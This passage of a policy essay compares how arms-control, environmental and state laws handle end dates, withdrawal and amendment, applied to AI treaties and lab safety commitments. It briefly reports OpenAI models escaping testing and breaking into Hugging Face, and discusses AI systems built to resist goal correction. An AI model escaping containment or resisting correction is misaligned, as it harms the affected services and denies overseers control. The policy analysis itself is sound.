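By 1995 the European allies had received American security guarantees and no longer opposed making the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent. The main resistance came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries. Critics complained that the nuclear powers had done too little to disarm, and some proposed a series of fixed terms to keep up the pressure. On 11 May 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely and adopted disarmament goals and a stronger review process. *A subtle call to greatness* credits American diplomacy with the extension.

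States without nuclear weapons gave up valuable leverage when they agreed in 1995 to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, because the nuclear powers no longer needed their votes to keep it in force. The last three review conferences, the most recent in spring 2026, ended without an agreed document.

The treaty has held anyway. In *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!*, Horovitz and Schneider (2026) point out that of the more than 20 states that have considered acquiring nuclear weapons since it took effect, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have them today. They attribute the treaty's strength to its members' shared interest in limiting the number of nuclear powers, and add that American security guarantees reduce the temptation to become one. They think observers pay too much attention to the review conferences.

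A member may leave the NPT on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must describe those events to the other members and the UN Security Council. Drawing on their experience negotiating the treaty, Bunn and Timerbaev (2005) argue in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* that its drafters required notice to the Council so that it could respond if a withdrawal threatened peace.

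North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, after inspectors asked to look for evidence of undeclared plutonium. The waiting period left time for talks with the United States, and North Korea suspended its notice one day before it would have taken effect. In 2003 it revived the notice and claimed it had to wait only one more day. Bunn and Timerbaev consider its reasons for withdrawing inadequate, but China and Russia insisted on negotiation and the UN Security Council did nothing to stop it. In 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear weapon, using plutonium from a reactor it had run while it was a member. The treaty's withdrawal clause did not require a departing state to give up what it had built.

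### A fixed term with one extension

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. It took effect in February 2011 for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five years. The two governments extended it for the full five years in early 2021, two days before it would have expired. President Biden had been in office for only two weeks, far too little time to negotiate a new treaty and win the two-thirds Senate vote it would have needed. The extension clause kept the limits in force because it let him act without that vote.

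In February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in New START. The treaty had a withdrawal clause but no provision for suspension. According to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Russia justified the step by alleging that the United States was not complying. Russia said it would still respect the limit on warheads, but it refused inspections. The treaty allowed no second extension and expired in February 2026 without a successor, ending an era of treaty limits on the two countries' strategic forces that began in 1972.

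The war in Ukraine did more than the treaty's end date to destroy the cooperation behind New START. But the end date allowed the treaty's limits to lapse without either government giving notice. Otherwise, one of them would have had to withdraw openly to remove the limits. The International Coffee Agreements survived repeated renegotiation because their members still expected to gain from cooperating. A fixed term is much riskier between rivals who may not be talking to each other when it expires.

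### Sanctions that return automatically

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to restrict its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The restrictions had staggered end dates. Limits on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, were due to ease after about ten years, and the cap on enrichment levels after fifteen. Inspectors could monitor Iran's supplies of uranium ore for twenty-five years.

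Critics of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal complained that Iran only had to wait for the limits on its nuclear program to expire. President Trump gave this as one of his reasons for leaving the deal in May 2018. He did not have to give notice because the deal was a political agreement with no withdrawal clause. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later.

The enforcement clause of the Iran nuclear deal, known as snapback, reversed the usual default in the UN Security Council. Normally, any permanent member can veto new sanctions. But if a participant in the deal reported serious non-compliance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia could not protect Iran by itself. The United States tried to use the clause in 2020, but most Council members said it had lost the right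 to do so by leaving the deal.

Snapback, the nuclear deal's mechanism for restoring UN sanctions on Iran, was itself due to expire on 18 October 2025. Britain, France and Germany triggered it on 28 August, by which time Iran had accumulated more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, above the deal's limit of 3.67%. Only four of the Security Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned in late September.

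The three governments had to use the power before the end date or lose it, and the reversed default worked as its drafters intended. It restored the sanctions, but not the restrictions that Iran had abandoned years earlier. Russia and China, the most important holdouts, refused to recognise the sanctions, and the clause could not force them to comply.

### Adjustments that bind every member

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has no end date. A member may leave on one year's notice after its first four years of obligations, but none has done so.

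Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the schedule for reducing a listed chemical through an "adjustment". If they can't reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can approve one, if they include majorities of both the developing countries and the other members. An adjustment normally takes effect six months after the UN formally notifies the members. It binds all of them, including any that voted against it, without ratification by national parliaments. By contrast, an amendment to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) binds only the members that ratify it, and the treaty has never been amended.

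The original Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. As evidence of damage to the ozone layer grew, the members agreed in 1990 to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which each state must ratify. When the members added hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, in 2016, the United States took six years to ratify the change.

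Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol worked partly because companies found substitutes for CFCs and scientists could measure the ozone layer. Members also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries outside the protocol, so leaving would have been expensive. An AI treaty could use the same procedure to lower a limit on computing power as algorithms improve. But governments would be much less willing to let others outvote them on a technology with military uses.

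| Agreement | Duration | Leaving | When circumstances changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years, then indefinite | Three months' notice, with reasons | Members made it permanent, and North Korea left |
| New START | Ten years, plus up to five | Three months' notice, with reasons | Extended in 2021, expired in 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Staggered end dates | No clause | The United States left, and UN sanctions later returned |
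| Montreal Protocol | Indefinite | One year's notice after four years | Members brought the deadlines forward |

### Exit terms for AI

The Council of Europe's convention on AI has no end date. A party can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and its withdrawal takes effect at the start of the month after a three-month notice period. An amendment needs approval from the Committee of Ministers, which represents the organisation's member governments, and then acceptance by every party, so one government could block a change that all the others wanted. The convention mostly sets out general principles on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it lets states exempt their national security activities. Koremenos has observed that the United States may accept a permanent treaty because its terms are too vague to require much. The same reasoning could apply to this convention because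 it requires little of its parties.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes limiting the most capable AI systems by restricting the computing power that developers can use. It borrows the "extraordinary events" withdrawal clause from weapons treaties and requires six months' notice. Like the escape clauses in company policies, this clause lets the party that wants to withdraw judge whether the condition has been met.

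In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, published a stricter draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The agreement would last indefinitely and require 12 months' notice of withdrawal. It adds barriers to withdrawal beyond those the researchers readily found in earlier treaties, because one country's departure could start a race. Leaving most treaties ends a state's future obligations, but a state that left this one would still not be free to build superintelligence. The remaining members could take "protective actions" against it, and the barriers to withdrawal are meant to make such action less necessary.

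Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, looked for a way to end an AI treaty once it had achieved its purpose. None of the treaties he surveyed set specific criteria for this. He proposes a five-year limit on the computing power used to train AI systems. During that time, a new organisation would set out the conditions under which the limit could safely be relaxed. These would have to cover misuse, AI systems that escape human control, and wider harm to society. If the members had not accepted the conditions after five years, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end.

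This avoids guessing now what safe development will require. But the treaty would lapse if its members failed to agree, so a government that wanted to resume development could reject both the conditions and the extension. Finke also acknowledges that developers who expected a treaty to expire could use its last years to prepare for rapid expansion.

### Making restraint believable

A country with a large lead in AI would have trouble reassuring its rivals even if it wanted to. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a future in which the United States might gain AI powerful enough to threaten the survival of other states. A rival that expected this might attack first. The United States could promise never to use its advantage that way, but its rivals would have to believe it would keep the promise after becoming far more powerful. This is a severe case of time inconsistency,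 made worse because American leaders and their aims may change in the meantime.

Making a promise costly would do little to deter a government from breaking it if the money is spent either way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aggressive government would gain 500 by exploiting its lead. It might spend 50 on gestures of goodwill to avoid an attack, but it would still gain 500 by breaking its word afterward. If it instead placed 50 in escrow, to be lost only if it broke its promise, the gain would fall to 450. The deposit would have to exceed 500 to remove the incentive. Patell and Guest regard escrow as one of the more promising methods, but the gains from a decisive lead in AI could be too large for any deposit to match.

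The leading state could also try to make the threatening act impossible, for example by building AI systems that always refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and rivals would need proof that no secret system existed. The guarantee would also have to survive when one generation of AI helped build the next. A possible solution is for each system to refuse to help create a successor that lacks the same guarantee.

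Patell and Guest warn that such a guarantee could be dangerous if it worked. Developers need to be able to change an AI system's goals to correct mistakes, and this method would deliberately suppress that ability. It could also lock in badly chosen or malicious principles. Later citizens can still replace a constitution that forbids amendment, but people might have no comparable way to replace AI systems that resisted correction.

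A guarantee may not need to be permanent. If rivals expect to catch up with the United States, it would need to last only until they do. They are also likely to be unsure whether the United States could gain an advantage it could abuse, or would want to abuse it. In that case, several imperfect measures together might be enough to persuade them that an attack would be unwise.

### Notice periods for a fast technology

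Notice periods in older arms treaties were short compared with the time it took to build the weapons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size and number of battleships, required two years' notice of withdrawal. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and its first new battleship, the *Yamato*, entered service seven years later. The United States left a treaty limiting missile defences in June 2002, after six months' notice, and installed the first interceptor in Alaska two years later. In both cases, other governments had years to respond after learning of the decision.

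Finke proposes a notice period of only four months for withdrawing from an AI treaty, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If a country outside the treaty got enough chips to catch up and started building, the members could leave in time to stay ahead. He would not include a withdrawal clause if the members were confident that no outsider could catch up.

This calculation serves a member that needs to leave quickly. But members that fear another member's departure want a notice period long enough to negotiate or prepare. They can't count on construction delays, because the departing state may already have data centres full of chips running permitted AI services. It could plan a larger training run during the notice period and switch the chips to it on the day the treaty stopped applying. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so a delay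 of even three or four months could matter a great deal.

A 12-month notice period like the MIRI draft's would give the other members more time, but a government that feared losing a decisive race might not wait that long. It could cheat in secret or announce that it no longer felt bound, as North Korea did when it claimed to need only one more day of notice. A long notice period therefore protects the remaining members only if inspectors keep their access until it ends and can quickly detect a forbidden training run.

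The computing power that a departing state already controls may matter more than the length of its notice period. A state with few advanced chips would need many months to obtain them and build a data centre, even if the treaty let it leave the next day. A state that already had enough chips could be ready to train a forbidden model as soon as the notice period ended, whether it lasted three months or twelve.

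## Clauses that combine binding with revision

The Montreal Protocol holds each member to its first four years of obligations but lets members tighten its limits without a new treaty. Drafters of AI commitments could likewise make a rule rigid in some respects and flexible in others.

### A ban on change that expires

Temporary entrenchment protects a rule from amendment until a set date. Article V of the US Constitution protected two clauses this way until 1808. One stopped Congress from prohibiting the import of enslaved people, and the other required Congress to divide any direct tax among the states by population. The slave-trade clause expired along with its protection, and a ban that Congress had already passed took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed. The tax clause stayed in force but became open to amendment, and in 1913 the Sixteenth Amendment exempted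 income taxes from it.

The 1808 date was a compromise with Deep South delegates, who would not accept an immediate power to ban the slave trade. People may accept a time-limited rule when they would reject a permanent one. But James Madison objected at the convention that twenty years was long enough for the trade to do all the harm he feared. South Carolina reopened its ports to slave ships in 1803, and traders brought in roughly 40,000 people before the ban. Temporary entrenchment protects a bad rule as firmly as a good one until it expires, and people who profit from the rule can profit as much as possible before then.

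An AI company could give up the power to weaken a new safeguard for 18 months after adopting it, for example by promising this in contracts with its customers. This would protect the rule while it has few defenders. Legislators postponed the EU's high-risk duties and replaced Colorado's act during that early period. An American legislature generally can't bind itself this way by ordinary statute, but it can bind a regulator, for example by barring it for two years from exempting any developer. Several generations of models may appear in that time, so temporary entrenchment suits rules about who sees the evidence and who must approve a release better than it suits technical limits.

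### Amendments in one direction

California's legislature can't amend a law that voters passed by initiative without another popular vote, unless the law permits it. The drafters can attach conditions to that permission. Proposition 24, a privacy initiative that voters approved in November 2020, does this in *Sec. 25. Amendment*. A simple majority of each house can change the act with the governor's signature, provided the changes "further the purpose and intent" of the act. Californians for Consumer Privacy, the campaign behind the initiative, calls this a "one-way ratchet" in its *Summary by Section*.

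The sponsors wanted the clause because they distrusted the legislature. They complained in the initiative's filed text (the California Attorney General's *Amendments to Version 3*) that in 2019 legislators had considered many changes to an earlier privacy law before it took effect, some of which would have weakened it significantly.

California legislators can still strengthen the act easily. In 2023 they passed *CA AB1194*, which narrowed an exemption for life-threatening emergencies so that a search for abortion services no longer counts as one. The state's Political Reform Act of 1974 has a similar clause, which the legislature has used to amend that law more than 200 times, according to SCOCAblog's *The Blattner doctrine*.

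Judges decide whether an amendment goes in the permitted direction. The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *Amwest Surety Ins. Co. v. Wilson* (1995). Proposition 103, a 1988 initiative, had cut many insurance rates by at least 20% and required a state commissioner to approve later changes in advance. Legislators could amend it only to further its purposes, and only by a two-thirds vote of each house. In 1990 they voted unanimously to exempt surety insurance, which pays out if, for example, a builder fails to finish a job. They declared that the exemption furthered the initiative's purpose by clarifying what the initiative covered.

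The court said it would uphold an amendment if "any reasonable construction" showed that it furthered the initiative's purposes. It struck the exemption down even under this lenient test, because the initiative had plainly covered surety insurance, leaving nothing to clarify. An insurer argued that the exemption would let the commissioner concentrate on other kinds of insurance, such as car insurance, but the court replied that voters had deliberately given the commissioner more work. The court also worried that if judges simply trusted the legislature, drafters of later initiatives might allow no amendments at all, and correcting even a drafting error would then take a popular vote. A lower court, the California Court of Appeal, later struck down another amendment to Proposition 103 in *Foundation for Taxpayer etc. Rights v. Garamendi*.

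The privacy clause did less to stop a 2021 bill that let boat dealers and manufacturers share customers' details for recalls and warranty repairs, even if a customer had told them not to. The bill declared that it furthered the initiative's purposes. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *AB 335 (Boerner Horvath)* (2021), warned that the bill arguably broke the amendment clause, because customers could already allow such sharing and the bill only removed their right to refuse. It still passed by 77 votes to 0 and 38 to 0, according to its sponsor's statement, the National Marine Manufacturers Association's *California Assembly approves AB 335, ensuring manufacturers comply with Consumer Protection Law* (2021). The governor signed it that October. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, an advocacy group that had opposed the bill, still considered it a violation in its *2021 California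 Legislative Session Privacy Recap* (2021).

A one-way clause therefore needs somebody willing to sue. The group that drafted Proposition 103 joined the surety case to defend it, but few organisations would pay for a lawsuit over boat owners' contact details, so small exemptions can accumulate.

The drafters also decide what kinds of changes count as progress. In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, proposed a California initiative on chatbots and children. Any later change would have needed a two-thirds vote of the legislature. A critic quoted in LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* objected that legislators couldn't just return in a year or two to address new dangers. According to Decrypt's *Coalition Urges OpenAI to Scrap AI Ballot Measure Over Child Safety Concerns*, opponents also complained that the measure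 tied amendments to standards such as supporting "economic progress". Companies could have used that standard to challenge an expensive safeguard.

OpenAI paused the campaign, and in September 2026 California instead enacted chatbot rules as an ordinary statute, Adam's Law. The law is named after a teenager who killed himself after consulting ChatGPT. Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that OpenAI helped negotiate the law and supported the result. A later legislature can strengthen or weaken the law by a simple majority.

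A lenient court might accept almost any change to AI safety rules as an improvement. Anthropic defended both testing less often and ending its pause promise as better for safety, and either argument might pass a test of "any reasonable construction". One-way amendment works better where people agree on which change is stricter. For example, a law could let a regulator lengthen the notice that developers must give before a release, but require a new statute to shorten it.

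### Escape clauses that require an admission

A developer may come to believe that keeping a commitment does more harm than breaking it. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed an escape clause for cases where cautious developers slow down while incautious ones race ahead. A developer could continue development only if it believed that the risks from others were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the clause and that its own development was "no longer safe". It would also have to keep testing its models and working with governments on immediate limits for every developer, including itself.

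The admission acts as a penalty, so a company that wants to avoid it has a reason to finish its safeguards in time. METR expected developers to prioritize safeguards for this reason. Karnofsky recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one of his goals was to create "forcing functions" for AI companies.

OpenAI's April 2025 clause is more comfortable to invoke than METR's version, because the company has to judge that lowering its safeguards does not meaningfully add to the danger. Under METR's version, a developer would have to say that AI systems, including its own, posed an immediate risk of catastrophe. That is much harder to present favorably, particularly for a company whose shareholders might sue. Its lawyers would press for vaguer wording or a way to avoid using the clause.

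The easiest way for a developer to avoid an escape clause is to amend the policy, as Anthropic did in 2026. The clause therefore has to cover amendments too. If a developer removes a duty it expects to breach within, say, six months, the policy could require the same admission as using the clause would.

METR's list of people to inform also leaves out the public. If employees and officials stayed silent, as they might, customers would not know that the company considered its own work unsafe. A statute could require the company to publish the admission and repeat it every 90 days while it relied on the clause. The company would then have to keep justifying an exception it might otherwise treat as permanent. A regulator or outside auditor would still need to check the claim about competitors, because every developer in a close race could make the same claim about the others.

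### Delay and reasons before loosening a rule

METR also wanted developers to avoid changing their policies in a "rushed or opaque way". Requiring a delay and published reasons addresses both problems.

In California, ordinary statutes take effect some time after enactment, which gives opponents a chance to demand a referendum. Legislators can skip the wait for an urgent measure, but this takes a two-thirds vote in each house, and the bill must state the facts that make it necessary for public peace, health or safety. A simple majority can still change the law, but the change takes longer to come into effect.

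The duty to state facts is weaker than it looks, because the California Supreme Court resolves doubts about an emergency in the legislature's favour. It explained in the surety case that whether an emergency exists is a question of fact for legislators. But it looked much more closely at the claim that the surety exemption furthered Proposition 103, and rejected it. Published reasons restrain a decision maker more if somebody can reject bad ones.

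SB 53 requires AI developers to explain changes to their safety commitments but not to delay them. A stricter law could let developers strengthen a safeguard immediately but require them to announce any weakening 90 days ahead, with evidence. Under such a law, Anthropic would have had to judge the models in its August 2026 Risk Report by its older, broader definition of dangerously fast AI research.

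Such a law would need an exception for safeguards that turn out to be harmful, like a monitoring tool that leaks users' conversations. The developer could switch the tool off immediately and say why, and the exception could end after 30 days unless a regulator extended it.

Revisions that tighten one duty and loosen another are harder to classify. Treating them all as weakenings would delay some useful changes, but a company could avoid delaying the stricter part by publishing it separately. If nobody can veto a revision, the delay won't stop a company that is determined to make it.

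### Choosing the default

These clauses govern how people change a rule, but drafters must still decide what happens if nobody acts. A simple model helps with that choice. Let q be the chance that a rule is still right on its proposed end date. With a sunset, the danger is that legislators fail to renew a good rule. With a permanent rule, the danger is that they fail to repeal a bad one. If we ignore wrongful renewals and repeals, the expected losses are:

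Sunset: q × (chance a good rule is not renewed) × (harm from lapse)

Permanence: (1 − q) × (chance a bad rule is not repealed) × (harm from staleness)

As an invented example, suppose q is 0.7, legislators renew a good rule with probability 0.8 and repeal a bad one with probability 0.4, and a stale rule causes 3 units of harm. The better default then depends on how much harm a lapse would cause.

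| Harm from lapse | Loss under a sunset | Loss under permanence | Better default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.4 | 0.3 × 0.6 × 3 = 0.54 | Permanence |
| 3 | 0.7 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.42 | 0.3 × 0.6 × 3 = 0.54 | Sunset |

The two defaults are equally good when the harm from a lapse is about 3.9. A rule with a 30% chance of being wrong can therefore still be worth making permanent if losing it would do enough damage.

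Improving the procedures can also make a sunset the better choice. With a lapse harm of 10, this would happen if legislators renewed good rules more than 92% of the time. A guaranteed vote, like the one Romano proposes, might bring them closer to that rate. A grace period after a missed deadline would also help by reducing the harm from a lapse.

### Three AI rules

The next table applies the model to three AI rules. The chances of renewal and repeal are the same as before, and the other values are again invented.

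| Rule | q | Harm from lapse | Harm from staleness | Loss under a sunset | Loss under permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report incidents | 0.9 | 4 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| Compute threshold | 0.2 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Limit on automated AI research | 0.5 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 6 |

A duty to report serious incidents should have no end date. Governments will probably want to know about accidents whatever AI systems look like in ten years, and the main harm from an outdated reporting form is wasted time. Companies may also come to support the duty after a serious incident. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked for a tougher version after its models escaped testing and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. If the duty had to be renewed periodically, legislators could not count on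 a recent incident to build such support each time.

A compute threshold is likely to become outdated, so under the model it should have an end date, but one that applies only to the number. If the whole law expired with it, every developer would escape its duties because legislators had failed to update one figure. The law could instead require a regulator to set a new threshold every two years and keep the old one in force until it does. This is closer to a review clause than a sunset, and it works only if the regulator may either raise or lower the threshold.

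The limit on automated AI research is the hardest of the three. One version is Amodei's proposed wait before a new model helps to build its successor. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests limiting the speed of AI development and requiring approval by a responsible outsider before a company decides to improve capabilities rapidly. A lapse at the wrong moment could do irreversible harm, so the table gives it a value of 100. But a needless limit could delay medical research or help a less careful country to catch up. If the harm from staleness were above 33 instead of 20, a sunset would have the lower expected loss. Nobody can estimate these harms well enough to be confident whether it does.

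An end condition may suit this limit better than an end date. METR suggested in 2023 that if a company's AI could automate AI research, the company might commit to pausing until protective measures had improved enough. A law could similarly keep the general limit in force while letting a regulator shorten the wait for companies that pass an outside review. The regulator would have to publish its reasons and allow some time to pass before a shorter wait took effect, but it could lengthen the wait immediately.

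### What the model omits

Leaving out wrongful renewals makes sunsets look better than they are. Suppose legislators renew an outdated compute threshold half the time because they don't examine it. This adds 0.8 × 0.5 × 5 = 2 to the loss under a sunset, bringing it to 2.2, only slightly less than the 2.4 under permanence. An end date does little good if legislators renew provisions without examining them, as they often did with the surveillance laws.

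Leaving out wrongful repeals makes permanence look better than it is. For the limit on automated research, an 8% chance that legislators repeal a good rule adds 0.5 × 0.08 × 100 = 4 to the loss under permanence, which eliminates its advantage. However, the industry pressure that leads to wrongful repeal would probably also make renewal less likely. If the chance of renewal fell from 0.8 to 0.7, the loss under a sunset would rise from 10 to 15. For such a rule, protection against hasty loosening may matter as much as the choice of default.

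The model also covers only a single date. A one-day lapse does far less harm than a two-year lapse, and a stale rule does more harm the longer it stays. The model omits two effects that Gersen describes: companies may put off complying with a rule they expect to lapse, and an end date can make a rule easier to pass.

Finally, the model adds up harms that fall on different people. The public bears most of the harm when a good safety rule lapses, while developers and their customers bear most of the harm when a useless one stays. Legislators who think companies should bear more of the risk because companies profit from the technology would give extra weight to the harm from a lapse and choose permanence more often.
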